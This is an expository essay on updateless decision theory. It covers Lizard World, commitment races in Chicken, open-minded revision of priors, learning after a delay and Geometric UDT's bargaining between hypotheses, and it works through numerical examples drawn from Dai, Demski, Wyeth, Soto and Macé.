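A preference for simplicity penalizes a hypothesis that singles out Earth, since it takes longer to describe, but lizards who reward refusal in every world can be described without mentioning Earth. If they divided a fixed reward of $100,000 among 10,000 worlds, refusing on Earth would earn only $10 in Lizard World, which is worth one cent ex ante. But they could instead give the whole reward only to agents who refuse in every world, and then a single payment on Earth would forfeit all of it.

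Variations on Dai's god example can separate the harms. Suppose the agent gives the god a prior probability of 0.001, which is far too high, and the reward for never eating apples is again $100,000. A lifetime of apples is worth $50 to the agent, so it abstains. If the god would send a sign in half of all years, 20 years without one would divide the agent's credence by about a million, and the agent could start eating apples. An updateless agent would plan to do the same, because the god, if it existed, would almost certainly have sent a sign by then.

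| Hypothesis with too much prior weight | Agent that conditions first | Updateless agent |
|---|---|---|
| A god who sends signs | Eats apples after years without a sign | Does the same |
| A god who never shows itself | Never eats apples | Never eats apples |
| Lizard World | Ignores the lizards | Obeys them forever |

Dai is right that conditioning offers no protection against a god who never shows itself. Only a better prior would help either agent in that case. In Lizard World, however, two agents can have exactly the same faulty prior and only the updateless one suffers, because it still judges actions by that prior after seeing the evidence.

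### Opposite worlds that might cancel

Another reader objected that strange worlds change the agent's behaviour only if they favour one choice overall. For every Lizard World that rewards refusing Omega, there might be an Anti-Lizard World that rewards paying, and their effects would cancel.

With the figures above, the expected rewards from the two worlds don't have to cancel exactly for the agent to pay. If Anti-Lizard World offers the same $100,000 and has a prior probability of 0.0006, paying is worth about $105 and refusing $100, so the agent pays. If the probability is 0.0005, paying is worth about $95 and the agent refuses. Larger rewards require the two probabilities to be closer. If both rewards were $100 million, the agent would refuse if Lizard World's probability exceeded Anti-Lizard World's by more than about 0.00000045.

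There is no obvious reason to expect such a close match. In Solomonoff's prior, each extra bit halves a program's weight. If each world had only one program, and Anti-Lizard World's were one bit longer than Lizard World's, Anti-Lizard World would have a probability of only 0.0005.

Demski conceded that he had overstated his case and made a weaker claim. He expects that, unless someone designs a broad prior to avoid the problem, there will be many situations where the agent's actions depend more on worlds it isn't in than on what it knows about the one it is in. This seems plausible, but neither he nor his critic calculated how much of the influence from other worlds would cancel out in any actual broad prior, so it is unclear how common these situations would be.

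### Mistakes in mathematics

Wyeth, in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, argues that updateless choice makes a mistaken prior much more dangerous, especially if the prior includes mistakes about mathematics. He expects agents with reasonable priors to eventually agree as they learn, which makes a poor starting point tolerable. An agent that keeps judging its policies by its original prior loses this benefit.

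Wyeth also asks which starting point the agent should use. On the strictest view, it should keep every commitment it would have made even before it existed, because others may have examined its code when deciding whether to create it. It would then choose as if it knew no facts about the universe, except perhaps what pure reason can establish. Wyeth talked to many updateless decision theorists over a week and found that they disagreed about how far back to go.

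A more moderate agent could start from the time when it first knew the basic facts about its world. Wyeth argues that it couldn't simply make all its commitments then, because a bounded agent can't think through every possible commitment at once. It has to work out later what it would have committed to, and by then it may know much more mathematics. Under Dai's theory, it must still use its earlier mathematical beliefs as well as its earlier beliefs about the world. An agent could therefore follow a stupid strategy forever because it was once wrong about mathematics. Wyeth says he would not build a robot that way.

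An agent can avoid some of these mistakes by planning to act on its proofs, but only if its prior correctly relates proofs to truth. Suppose it starts with a credence of 0.9 in a conjecture, later finds a disproof, and is then offered a bet that wins $10 if the conjecture is true and loses $10 if it is false. A coherent agent would have assigned zero probability to finding a valid disproof of a true conjecture. But an immature reasoner might have thought itself equally likely to find one whether the conjecture was true or false. Under that prior, accepting the bet after finding the disproof still has an expected value of 0.9 × $10 − 0.1 × $10, or $8.

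An agent that only conditioned this prior on the discovery would also accept the bet, since its credence in the conjecture would stay at 0.9. A logical inductor can assign new credences as it reasons, so it does not need the right conditional credence in advance, and its credence in a disproved sentence eventually falls towards zero. The persistent error in this example therefore comes from keeping an immature mathematical prior, whether the agent uses it to form beliefs or to choose policies.

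Waiting longer before fixing the prior would remove some errors, but Soto points out that an agent never knows enough to stop learning, because there is always more to learn and it is hard to tell in advance which parts will be useful. He thinks that even people today, who have learned a great deal without obvious strategic harm, might make a serious mistake by fixing their prior now.

### Commitment races

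*Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* challenges the hope that superintelligent AI systems would avoid conflict simply by being updateless. Soto's main example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each must swerve or go straight. Suppose the payoffs to you are:

| | The other driver swerves | The other driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| You swerve | 5 | 0 |
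| You go straight | 10 | −100 |

In the game of Chicken, you will never crash if you wait to see what the other driver does and then choose your best response. But a driver who knows you will do this can commit to going straight and force you to swerve. Each of you would do better to commit first, which leads to a commitment race, where each agent tries to commit before the other does.

You can learn about an opponent by thinking about the game as well as by watching. Your reasoning may convince you that the other driver will go straight, and then it is too late to benefit from making a commitment of your own. An agent that foresees this may commit before it has thought very much.

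Suppose you think there is a 2% chance that the other driver has already committed to going straight, and that otherwise they will swerve whether you commit or wait. Committing is worth 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 100, or 7.8. Waiting is worth 0.98 × 5, or 4.9, since you would swerve if you saw that the other driver had committed. So you commit. If the other driver has the same prior and reasons the same way, you crash and each lose 100, although you each thought the chance of this was only 2%.

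Yudkowsky replied to Soto that an updateless agent should never need to stay ignorant, unless some perverse agent punishes it for learning, at a loss to itself. The drivers fit his account, in which an agent that learns something does what its past self would have wanted. Each could have planned to swerve on seeing that the other had committed, but their past selves wanted them to keep going, because under the prior that was worth 7.8 and the plan to swerve was worth 4.9.

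Soto answered that the real difficulty is deciding when an agent's actions should depend on new information. An agent that uses new information can respond well to what others do, but this can also let others exploit the agent. Whether the benefit is worth the risk depends on the agent's prior, so agents with different priors may choose policies that clash. Soto said he had read no convincing argument that most superintelligent systems would arrive at beliefs that let them coordinate.

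One reader thought updateless agents could escape these races by deterring bullies. In the example, you could plan to go straight 5% of the time against a driver who has committed. That driver would then expect 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100, or 4.5, which is less than the 5 available if both swerve. Soto agreed that practical improvements like this were possible, but doubted they would work against every opponent. The other driver might have a different idea of a fair outcome and plan to punish you for acting on yours. Your policy also couldn't influence a driver who committed before thinking about it.

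The faulty prior accounts for only part of the danger. If each driver thought the other had more than a 1 in 21 chance of committing, both would prefer to wait. But a driver who knew the other was waiting would want to commit. Their beliefs can be accurate and stable if each commits with probability 1 in 21, which makes committing and waiting equally good. They would still crash once in every 441 games on average.

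Agents that update can get into the same race if they have a way to bind themselves, such as throwing the steering wheel out of the window. Updateless agents need no such device, because they keep to their plan even after they see the other driver coming. An updating agent that can't bind itself will swerve in time, but this makes it easy to bully. Soto compares updateless agents to gamblers who maximise their expected wealth and tend to go broke sooner than more cautious ones. He also notes that easily exploited agents may lose most of what they have, and he leaves open which kind would last longer.

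### Whether a better prior is the cure

Dai is not sure that a prior is purely subjective, and he thinks working out what our priors should be is part of philosophy. On this view, Lizard World shows that we have not finished that work, not that updateless choice is wrong. Wyeth also allows that the answer might be a carefully built prior under which nearly all commitments look bad until the agent has become more intelligent, and he would be glad to learn of one.

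Demski treats it as an open problem whether a prior can be rich enough for learning and still avoid traps like Lizard World. One approach is to use a prior that limits how much events in one world can depend on what the agent does in another. His imaginary defender objects that this would be advising the agent to be delusional, unless there is some reason to think reality has the same limit. Demski grants, at least for now, that reality doesn't forbid Lizard World or the weekly mugging.

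Demski compares the limit to the assumption, common in theories of how agents learn by exploring, that the environment contains no deadly traps. The real world does contain some, but an agent that took every possible trap seriously could not rationally explore. He also suspects that a bounded agent might satisfy the limit automatically, since it can believe in only finitely many specific connections between worlds at once. But one connection was enough to make the agent refuse Omega in the Lizard World example, so keeping the number finite would not exclude every harmful case.

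A designer could set the prior probability of Lizard World to zero. The agent would then pay Omega, and it would lose nothing by ignoring Lizard World if that world does not exist. But the designer would have to think of every similar world beforehand and judge correctly which ones to take seriously. One reader of Demski's essay doubted that any general rule could do this. He thought that an agent that updates is vulnerable to situations where learning leaves it worse off, that one that doesn't update is stuck with whatever prior it has, and that nobody can tell in general which updates are safe.

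Dai's remedy would work for an agent that started with a good enough prior. A bounded agent usually discovers the faults in its prior later, by thinking more or by observing its world. If it concludes next year that 0.001 was far too high a probability for Lizard World, it can lower that number only by giving up the prior it was supposed to keep.

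## Revising the prior and choosing the plan again

An updateless agent could keep judging whole plans ex ante but let itself replace the prior it uses to judge them. Macé and colleagues proposed this in 2023. They worried that commitment races would push early AI systems to bind themselves to a strategy before they had thought of something that would have changed it. Any agent that commits itself while its list of possibilities is incomplete faces the same problem.

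### Closed-minded and open-minded agents

Macé and colleagues call the moment when an agent becomes updateless "time 0". Suppose the agent later conceives of a possibility it had never considered. If it is *closed-minded*, it ignores the discovery and carries on with its plan. If it is *open-minded*, it works out the prior it should have had at time 0 over all the possibilities it can now conceive of. It then follows the best policy by that prior among those consistent with everything it has done so far.

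Suppose the coin agent thinks of the weighted coin only after it has seen heads and bought the $0.60 ticket. It can no longer follow a policy of declining the ticket. But under a prior that includes the weighted coin, the ticket is worth only about $0.42, as before, so the agent should sell it if somebody offers $0.50. A closed-minded agent would still value the ticket at about $0.67 and keep it.

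Closed-mindedness has the advantage of dynamic consistency. But the original plan can be poor if its prior left out something important, and sometimes the agent can't carry it out at all. A chess player may plan to castle on her next move and then learn that the rules forbid castling out of check. Macé and colleagues don't consider impossible plans a serious problem, because a closed-minded agent could be open-minded in such cases or choose the permitted policy closest to its original one.

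Macé and colleagues stress that open-minded revision is not conditioning, because the agent writes a new prior over a longer list of possibilities. The agent then chooses its policy using this new prior, without first conditioning on its observations.

### Alice and the predictor

Macé and colleagues illustrate their proposal with a version of Chicken in which Alice plays against a predictor. The predictor foresees her whole policy and then makes whichever move is best for itself. Alice sees this move and responds. Each player can swerve or drive straight on ("dare"). Alice gets 0, her best result, if the predictor swerves and she dares. She gets −1 if it dares and she swerves, and −10 if both dare and they crash.

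If Alice's policy is to swerve after a dare, the predictor will dare and she will get −1. If her policy is to always dare, the predictor will swerve to avoid a crash and she will get 0. She knows of no other kind of opponent, so she adopts that policy and is certain that the predictor will swerve.

Then the predictor dares. Alice's prior gave this event a probability of zero, so she can't condition on it. But it makes her consider for the first time that the predictor may be "crazy", meaning that it dares whatever her policy is. A crazy predictor could like crashes, or it could have dared by mistake. Macé and colleagues think similar cases are more likely in bargaining, where an opponent may have committed to an idea of fairness that the agent has never thought of.

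Let p be the probability that Alice should have given the crazy type at time 0. She has two policies to compare:

| Policy | Normal predictor | Crazy predictor | Ex ante value | Value if p = 0.5 | Value if p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always dare | 0 | −10 | −10p | −5 | −0.5 |
| Swerve after a dare | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Swerving after a dare is the better policy if p is above 1/10. If Alice divides her credence evenly between the two types, p is 1/2 and she should swerve. Macé and colleagues admit that this way of setting a prior is unrealistic. They suggest she could instead consider which evolutionary processes could have shaped her opponent and which strategies those processes tend to produce.

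When p is 0.05, always daring is worth −0.5, which is better than −1, so open-minded Alice dares. She can work out that she is about to crash, because a normal predictor would have foreseen her policy and swerved. She accepts the crash for the same reason that an updateless agent pays Omega. An agent with the same revised prior that conditioned before choosing would instead compare −1 with −10 and swerve, whatever the value of p.

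### Exploitation through awareness growth

A normal predictor can take advantage of Alice's open-mindedness. It foresees what she will do with her current concepts and what she will do if she thinks of the crazy type. Suppose p is 1/2. If the predictor swerves, the crazy type will never occur to Alice and she will dare. If the predictor dares, she will think of the crazy type, revise her prior and swerve. So the predictor dares, and open-minded Alice gets −1, whereas closed-minded Alice would have got 0.

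Macé and colleagues call this being exploitable through awareness growth. An agent is exploitable in this way if some adversary does best by making the agent aware of something, and the agent's best policy afterward does worse against that adversary than its previous best policy would have done. The agent evaluates both policies with its new awareness.

Alice would like to dare against normal predictors and swerve against crazy ones. But she sees only a dare in either case, so her policy must give the same response to both. If she plans to swerve, normal predictors will exploit her, and if she plans to dare, she will crash into crazy ones. When p is above 1/10, swerving has the higher ex ante value even though it is exploitable.

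The two requirements don't always conflict. If p is below 1/10, always daring satisfies both. Alice could also satisfy both if she could tell the types apart by sight, because she could plan to swerve only for crazy predictors. Normal predictors would foresee this and swerve, and with p at 1/2 her average result would be −0.5. In general, the conflict arises when an adversary can prompt a discovery that changes the agent's mind, and the change hurts the agent against that adversary but helps on average under the revised prior.

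### Choosing between the two versions

Macé and colleagues define two versions of open-minded updatelessness, each of which keeps one of these properties. In the *ex ante optimal* version, the agent always adopts the best available policy under its revised prior. In the *unexploitable* version, the agent does the same unless this would make it exploitable, in which case it sticks to a policy that was acceptable before the discovery.

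| What Alice does after the predictor dares | p = 0.05 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-minded | Dares | Dares |
| Open-minded, unexploitable | Dares | Dares |
| Open-minded, ex ante optimal | Dares | Swerves |
| Conditions on the dare, then chooses | Swerves | Swerves |

The unexploitable version matches closed-mindedness in this game, but not in all cases. A coin agent that follows the unexploitable version will revise its prior and sell the ticket for $0.50 if it thinks of the weighted coin unprompted and nobody stands to gain from the discovery.

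Macé and colleagues prefer the ex ante optimal version because they think the other puts too much weight on avoiding exploitation. The payoffs support their view when p is 1/2. Alice then considers normal and crazy predictors equally likely, and always daring gets her 1 more than swerving against a normal predictor but 9 less against a crazy one. She would not have done better by knowing about the crazy type from the start, because with the same prior she would have planned to swerve, and normal predictors would have dared.

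This defence assumes that the revised prior is the right standard. Under Alice's original prior, always daring was worth 0 and swerving after a dare was worth −1, so her earlier self would have judged the new policy a mistake. But that self had not thought of a crazy predictor, which is the only reason she was certain that the predictor would swerve. She would presumably have wanted a better-informed self to correct her.

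That reason for revising is weaker when an adversary controls what the agent discovers. Suppose Alice decides that p should have been 0.12. Always daring is then worth −1.2, so she swerves. But there may be a third type of predictor, a bluffer, which always dares but swerves at the last moment if she dares too. Suppose that, had she also thought of bluffers, she would have given them a probability of 0.3 and lowered her probability for the crazy type to 0.084. Always daring would then be worth −0.84, since she gets 0 against a bluffer, so she should have dared.

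A normal predictor can therefore get Alice to swerve by making her think of the crazy type but not of bluffers, when she would have dared if she had thought of both. If she thinks of bluffers later, she can revise her prior again, but she can't take back the swerve. Under the fuller prior, the unexploitable version would have served her better in this case. Macé and colleagues' preference is most convincing when the agent's discoveries come from its own thinking or a neutral source, and less so when an opponent selects them.

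In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Soto doubts that open-mindedness removes the trade-off between learning and being hard to exploit. He sees it as a way to explore which partial commitments look best given what we currently know about game theory. He adds that others are still debating whether the proposal could achieve more.

### What "the prior one should have had" requires

An open-minded agent needs some way to decide what its earlier prior should have been. Macé and colleagues treat this method as an input to their model. They favour principles that assign a prior to any list of possibilities, so the agent can reapply them whenever the list grows. Reverse Bayesianism would not be enough, because it does not determine the credence in the new possibility, which Alice needs. Another option is to give more weight to simpler hypotheses, but Macé and colleagues expect general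 rules of this kind to be impractical to compute in many cases.

If Pettigrew is right that rationality only loosely constrains how agents respond to new awareness, two agents could start with the same credences, discover the crazy type at the same moment, and reasonably assign it probabilities of 0.05 and 0.5, which would lead one to dare and the other to swerve.

The agent must also separate the discovery from the evidence that came with it. When the predictor dares, Alice thinks of crazy predictors for the first time and also receives evidence that she may be facing one. Only the discovery should affect the prior she assigns to time 0. Suppose the right value of p was 0.05, but the dare is so vivid that she decides crazy predictors must be common and sets p at 0.5. She has then used the evidence to set her prior, and she swerves when she should have dared.

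A normal predictor that expects this mistake has a reason to dare. If it expects Alice to settle on 0.05, it will swerve, because she would dare back. The same applies to threats that Alice has never imagined. She can resist them if she considers how likely they were before anyone made them, but people are prone to hindsight bias, and an open-minded agent may be too.

Accuracy alone can't be the standard for the prior. If the coin in counterfactual mugging lands heads, the most accurate prior would have given heads a probability of 1, and an agent with that prior would refuse to pay. To say that the prior should have been 1/2, we need a standard beyond matching what happened. Demski concludes that anyone who asks which prior to use with updateless choice needs such a standard for probabilities. He calls it "subjectively objective", borrowing from Yudkowsky's view of ethics.

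In the discussion of Demski's essay, the reader who doubted that anyone can identify safe updates in general had the same doubt about revising one's prior. The beliefs an agent comes to endorse are another fact about the world, and somebody could punish the agent for responding to them. Demski was willing to assume this would not happen to get clean theoretical results, provided the theory still behaved fairly sensibly when the assumption failed. The reader preferred to study which revisions are safe for people in our particular environment.

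### When an agent would close its mind

An open-minded agent may at some point decide to fix its policy for good. Macé and colleagues think it would do so only if at least one of the following holds:

- Staying open-minded takes more computation.
- The agent believes that staying open-minded could give it beliefs or preferences that it doesn't currently endorse.
- Its environment treats open-minded and closed-minded agents differently, even when everything else about them is the same.

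A rival skilled at planting misleading ideas could supply the second reason. Chicken illustrates the third. Suppose Alice already knows about the crazy type and gives it a probability of 0.05. A normal predictor can foresee what she will do if her policy is fixed. If she might change her mind, it can't follow her reasoning, and it dares. So if she stays open-minded, both types will dare and the best she can get is −1. If she fixes a policy of always daring, normal predictors will swerve and her expected result is −0.5. She therefore has a reason to close her mind, even though she may later think of something that makes her regret it.

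The self-modification theorems of Demski and colleagues don't cover this choice, because they assume a fair environment and a single prior. An open-minded agent would have to estimate how well it will choose using priors it doesn't yet have over possibilities it can't yet describe. Macé and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate requires a model of the agent's beliefs about its own future beliefs, which their framework lacks.

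A reader of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* argued that open-minded updatelessness can itself recommend closing the agent's mind if the agent knows of a specific danger in staying open-minded, such as a rival that would punish it. If the agent knows of no such danger, the reader argued, it should stay open-minded, because it would be arbitrary to assume that doing so does more harm than good. The second claim seems too strong for an agent with a bad record. If its last ten revisions each followed a hint from a competitor and lost it money, it has a reason to be wary of the next hint, even if it can't say what the trick is.

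### Mathematics, principles and values

Macé and colleagues don't settle how to set a prior over mathematical claims, how to reason about what would follow if a false claim were true, or whether the agent should update on proofs. They also want to extend their proposal to agents that haven't considered every mathematical claim, and suggest that a framework Pettigrew published in 2020 might help.

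Suppose an agent first hears of a conjecture while reading a proof of it. Omega then presents the $10 version of the mugging, using the conjecture in place of a coin, and asks for the money because the conjecture is true. As with the digit of π, a coherent prior favours refusing. But a sensible mathematician who had not seen the proof might have given the conjecture a credence of 0.5, which favours paying. The agent had no earlier opinion, and the instruction to use the prior it should have had doesn't determine which of these two priors to use.

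The agent might try to remove from its prior everything it has observed and keep everything it has worked out, but a proof printed on a page is both an observation and a piece of mathematics. Soto, drawing on the philosopher W. V. Quine, doubts there is a sharp line between learning by calculation and learning by observation.

An agent may also discover a better principle for setting priors without thinking of any new possibility. The published proposal doesn't develop this case in detail, but one of its three authors, in a comment under Demski's essay, counts such "philosophy" as a second route to revision, alongside new awareness. This second route is needed in Lizard World, where the agent has already thought of the lizards and given them a probability of 0.001, so new awareness alone gives it no reason to change that number. If the agent comes to accept a principle that would have given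 them 0.0001, refusing Omega is worth only about $10 ex ante, compared with about $45 for paying, so it pays.

Principles that never changed would themselves be a fixed standard, much like the hidden ur-prior that Levi's critics can appeal to. If an agent's principles can change, it needs a way to judge whether a new one is better. Macé and colleagues hope that agents can adopt reasonable principles that nobody has discovered yet, particularly for mathematical priors, but say it isn't clear that any exist. Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) models some of their ideas differently, as a bargain between the hypotheses in the agent's prior.

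They also ask whether an agent should be open-minded about its values. Suppose Alice comes to think that a crash would be only half as bad as she had thought, worth −5. Always daring would then be the better policy for any p below 1/5 instead of 1/10. If p is 0.15, her old values favour swerving after a dare and her new ones favour daring. The proposal doesn't settle which values she should use to judge what she ought to have planned at time 0.

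## Decision rules that do not rely on one fixed prior

An open-minded agent replaces its prior when it thinks of something new, and has to work out what its prior should have been. Other proposals avoid that question. An agent could judge its plans by a prior that it updates on the evidence after a delay, or let the hypotheses in its prior bargain over the plan. It could also do without a prior and follow whichever advice has a good record.

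### Learning after a delay

In the essay that introduced Lizard World, Demski defines two conditions an agent might meet. The agent starts with a prior, P0. If it conditioned on everything it learned, it would have credences P1 after the first week, P2 after the second, and so on.

- **Learning-UDT:** for every n, there is a time after which all the agent's decisions agree with updateless choice under Pn.
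- **Eventual Learning:** at each time t, the agent makes an updateless choice under P*f(t)*, where f(t) is a stage that rises without limit as t does.

Suppose an agent follows Eventual Learning with a lag of a year, so it uses P0 for the first 52 weeks, P1 in week 53, P2 in week 54 and so on. From the first week, it faces the mugger who returns every week to ask for $100 because of a single coin toss. The agent learns in the first week that it lost the toss, so P1 includes the loss but P0 does not. It therefore pays for 52 weeks, a total of $5,200, and refuses from week 53 onwards. An agent that kept P0 would pay for as long as it lived.

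If Omega instead tosses a new coin every week, the same agent can keep paying. After more than a year of visits, the credences it held a year earlier reflect the rules of the game but not the latest toss. Demski wants an agent to behave this way, learning from experience what kind of problem it faces and then paying. The delay also limits the damage from Lizard World, because the agent stops giving the lizards any weight once it has known for a year that it is on Earth.

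The definition doesn't specify how long the lag should be. An agent with no lag, which uses Pt at time t, satisfies Eventual Learning even though it conditions on every toss and never pays. Demski has a slower rate in mind. A longer lag preserves more of the agent's early commitments, but makes the agent obey the lizards for longer.

Learning-UDT is harder to satisfy. In the weekly mugging on one coin, P0 always recommends paying and P1 always recommends refusing, so no series of decisions can eventually agree with both. Demski explained that agreement with each set of credences has to last, so an agent that meets the condition must keep following P0 even after it has later credences to use. Learning-UDT is therefore mainly a restriction on the prior, which must not recommend ignoring any piece of evidence forever. When Omega tosses a new coin each week, an agent can satisfy the condition,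 because P0 and all the later credences recommend paying on future tosses.

Under Eventual Learning, the agent is no longer dynamically consistent. In week 1, it can foresee that it will refuse to pay in week 53. Before any discount for delay, that payment is worth $4,950 under P0, so the agent would spend up to $4,950 on a device that forced it to pay. The imaginary defender in Demski's essay objects that any agent that updates will want to make itself updateless in this way.

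Demski answered that an updateless agent with a broad prior would probably modify itself too. He argued that if he could see that such an agent has trouble learning, a rational agent could see it as well. His later theorem about UDT 1.1 counts against this answer, because the theorem holds for foolish priors too. But a broad prior would include unfair worlds that reward or punish particular ways of thinking, and the theorem doesn't cover those.

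Demski uses Eventual Learning mainly to show how easily an updateless agent can fail to learn. He doesn't insist that rational agents must satisfy it.

### Which updates are safe

Soto doubts that any general rule can separate safe updates from unsafe ones, and had the same doubt about Eventual Learning. Delaying an update doesn't make it safe, because somebody could still punish the agent for making it.

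A rival who can predict the agent considers demanding $10 from it every week. Each time the agent refuses, the dispute costs each of them $30. An updateless agent that would refuse forever gives the rival no reason to start. An agent with a one-year lag also refuses at first, but from week 53 it takes the rival's demand as given, compares a loss of $10 with a loss of $30, and pays. The rival loses $1,560 in the first year of disputes and recovers this after another 156 weeks. If the rival is patient enough, the agent's willingness to learn makes the demand profitable.

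Demski thought the agent could still have some of both benefits. It could pay the weekly mugger a limited number of times, or some fraction of the time, to gain something from being updateless without sacrificing too much if it lost. Soto answered that the agent can act on what it knows in some weeks and ignore it in others, but must still choose between the two each week. Demski saw no conflict, since his claim was about a series of decisions.

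Soto preferred to study our particular environment, but Demski wasn't persuaded. Demski wanted to know which AI designs people should implement, and thought researchers could make their simplifying assumptions more realistic over time. The rival example supports Soto's point that a lag can't be safe against everyone. It doesn't show that all lags are equally bad, because a longer lag would make the rival's first stage harder.

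Another contributor to the discussion proposed dividing the agent's uncertainty by subject, so that it keeps its prior about physics but learns freely about logic. The agent would pay Omega when the mugging depends on a coin flip, but would stop paying when it depends on a digit of π that the agent has worked out. Someone else suggested a similar rule for an agent that would have calculated the digit after 1,000 days if Omega had never appeared. That agent might pay until day 1,000 and then stop.

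The contributor believed that a formal condition from the theory of Formal Computational Realism implies something like Eventual Learning, but had not yet proved it. The proposal uses "infra-Bayesian" ideas about physics. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel develop a decision theory of this type, in which each hypothesis covers both physical states and the results of computations. Such a theory can at least express the difference between not knowing how a coin landed and not having finished a calculation.

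Dividing the subjects this way would address Wyeth's worry that an agent could follow a stupid strategy forever because of an old mistake in mathematics. It would not help with Lizard World, because whether the lizards exist is a question about the physical world, and the agent would keep its prior probability of 0.001. The agent would also need a clear boundary between logic and observation, and Soto doubts that one exists.

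### Plans as bargains

Demski's 2024 essay also describes how an agent could treat its plan as a compromise between the possibilities it considers, so that it doesn't give up everything in one possibility to do better in another. He credits the idea to Scott Garrabrant and to Alexander Appel, who writes as Diffractor.

In Demski's example, an agent has $500 and Omega will ask it for $100 five times, always because of the same toss. For each payment, the agent would have received $10,000 if it had won the toss. The agent multiplies its final wealth if it wins by its final wealth if it loses, instead of averaging the two.

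| Payments | Final wealth if it lost | Final wealth if it won | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $400 | $10,500 | $5,450 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $300 | $20,500 | $10,400 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $200 | $30,500 | $15,350 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $100 | $40,500 | $20,300 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $0 | $50,500 | $25,250 | 0 |

The agent maximizes the average by paying all five times, which leaves it with nothing if it lost, and maximizes the product by paying twice.

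The multiplication comes from the Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule in game theory for dividing the benefits of an agreement. Each party has a fallback, what it gets without a deal. The rule selects the agreement with the largest product of the parties' gains over their fallbacks.

Demski's example assumes that both fallbacks are $0. If the fallback were instead the $500 that the agent keeps by always refusing, the agent in the losing case would be worse off after the first payment, and there would be no agreement. Demski acknowledges that the agent in the losing case gets nothing in return from a single mugging, and imagines that paying might belong to a larger bargain. Suppose Omega plays the $10 game in both directions, so that paying $10 in either case earns the agent $100 in the other. If the agent pays in both cases, it gains $90 in each, and would agree to the plan in both.

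*Geometric UDT* turns this idea into a decision rule. The agent divides its prior into hypotheses and works out what each could expect if the agent simply updated and then chose. That policy is the fallback. For each hypothesis h and policy π,

gain of h = expected utility of π if h is true − expected utility of the updating policy if h is true

The agent adopts the policy with the greatest product of gains. Two losses also have a positive product, so a policy with gains of −50 and −60 would score 3,000. The rule therefore needs to exclude any policy that does worse than the fallback under even one hypothesis.

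### Puppies and rainbows

Demski applies the rule to the AI system that doesn't know whether puppies or rainbows are valuable. The problem is difficult when each hypothesis implies that what happens in both worlds matters. Appel calls such hypotheses "nosy neighbours".

A hypothesis can be nosy without supposing that other worlds exist, as long as its own world contains facts about what would happen in them. For example, somebody in the puppy world might run a detailed simulation of the rainbow world. If mathematical statements are true or false, mathematics will contain a description of both worlds. One could give every nosy hypothesis a probability of zero, but Demski thinks human values may be nosy, so this could exclude the correct hypothesis.

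The two hypotheses have equal prior probability, and their values for each policy are as follows.

| Policy | If rainbows are valuable | If puppies are valuable | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make what is valuable in the actual world | 100 | 90 | 95 |
| Always make rainbows | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 0 | 180 | 90 |
| Always make the wrong thing | 100 | 90 | 95 |

An ordinary updateless agent makes only rainbows, as before. Geometric UDT uses the updating policy in the first row as its fallback. Making more rainbows would lower utility under the puppy hypothesis, and making more puppies would lower it under the rainbow hypothesis. Neither change is an improvement under both hypotheses, so the system keeps the updating policy.

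Each hypothesis has the same value in the last row as in the first, so bargaining alone can't decide between the two rows. The tie disappears if each hypothesis's values are calculated with even slightly more weight on its own world than on the other.

Bargaining can depart from updating when both hypotheses benefit. Suppose puppies are twice as easy to make in the rainbow world, and rainbows are twice as easy to make in the puppy world. Updating still gives the two hypotheses 100 and 90. Making puppies in the rainbow world and rainbows in the puppy world gives them 200 and 180, so the bargaining rule selects this exchange.

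An agent that bargains still acts as though it had a fixed prior, but with different weights. *Geometric UDT* distinguishes the agent's "honest" prior, which determines the fallback, from the "fair" prior, under which the chosen policy has the highest expected utility. In the case where no exchange is possible, the honest prior gives each hypothesis 1/2, while the fair prior gives the rainbow hypothesis 9/19 and the puppy hypothesis 10/19. Under the fair prior, all four policies have the same expected utility of about 94.7, so making rainbows everywhere no longer looks better than updating.

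The agent therefore still chooses updatelessly but no longer judges the plan by its own credences. Its choice can also depend on how it divides those credences into hypotheses. In counterfactual mugging with a $10 payment, if "the coin landed heads" and "the coin landed tails" are separate hypotheses, the agent refuses to pay because paying lowers its expected utility under the first. If "Omega tossed a fair coin" is a single hypothesis, paying raises its expected utility by $45, so the agent pays. Demski suggests giving more weight to more probable hypotheses, partly to make the division matter less, but this would not help here because any loss under the heads hypothesis rules out paying, whatever that hypothesis's weight.

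Lizard World shows the same strength and weakness. If the lizards reward agents on Earth for throwing banknotes into the sea, the agent will ignore them, because obeying would do worse than updating under the Earth hypothesis. But if they reward agents for refusing Omega, the updating policy already earns that reward under the Lizard World hypothesis. The agent then can't start paying Omega without doing worse than updating under that hypothesis, even if the hypothesis has a prior probability of 0.001.

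### Objections to the bargain

*Geometric UDT* acknowledges that directly opposed hypotheses are a serious problem. Suppose the system also considers the hypothesis that puppies are exactly as bad as they are good under the puppy hypothesis. Anything that helps one of these hypotheses hurts the other, so any permitted policy must leave both with a gain of zero. The product of the gains is then zero even for a policy that would benefit the rainbow hypothesis without affecting puppies. The product for the fallback is also zero, so the rule is indifferent between the two, even though the policy helps one hypothesis and hurts none.

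If every hypothesis has an exact opposite, no policy can improve on the fallback for one without harming another. Demski expects this to happen often with machine learning. He suggests the agent might bargain only among a "winning coalition" of hypotheses, chosen so that it very probably includes human values. The designer would then have to decide in advance which hypotheses to leave out, much as they would to remove Lizard World from a prior.

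One reader doubted that there was anything to fix. The reader argued that if both hypotheses about human values give both worlds equal weight, it doesn't matter which world the system is in, and rainbows take fewer resources to make. Demski agreed that the system should make rainbows if the equal weights are the best description of what people want. But he was assuming that people have true values that they haven't yet identified. If those are the puppy values, making only rainbows would be an avoidable catastrophe.

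The reader replied that nosiness undermines this defence. Someone who is unsure of her values, but wants them satisfied in every world whatever they turn out to be, still does best on average with rainbows. Demski accepted that he was looking for a guarantee that would hold whichever values were correct, rather than the best average. He compared this to how some statisticians look for methods that work whatever the true figure is.

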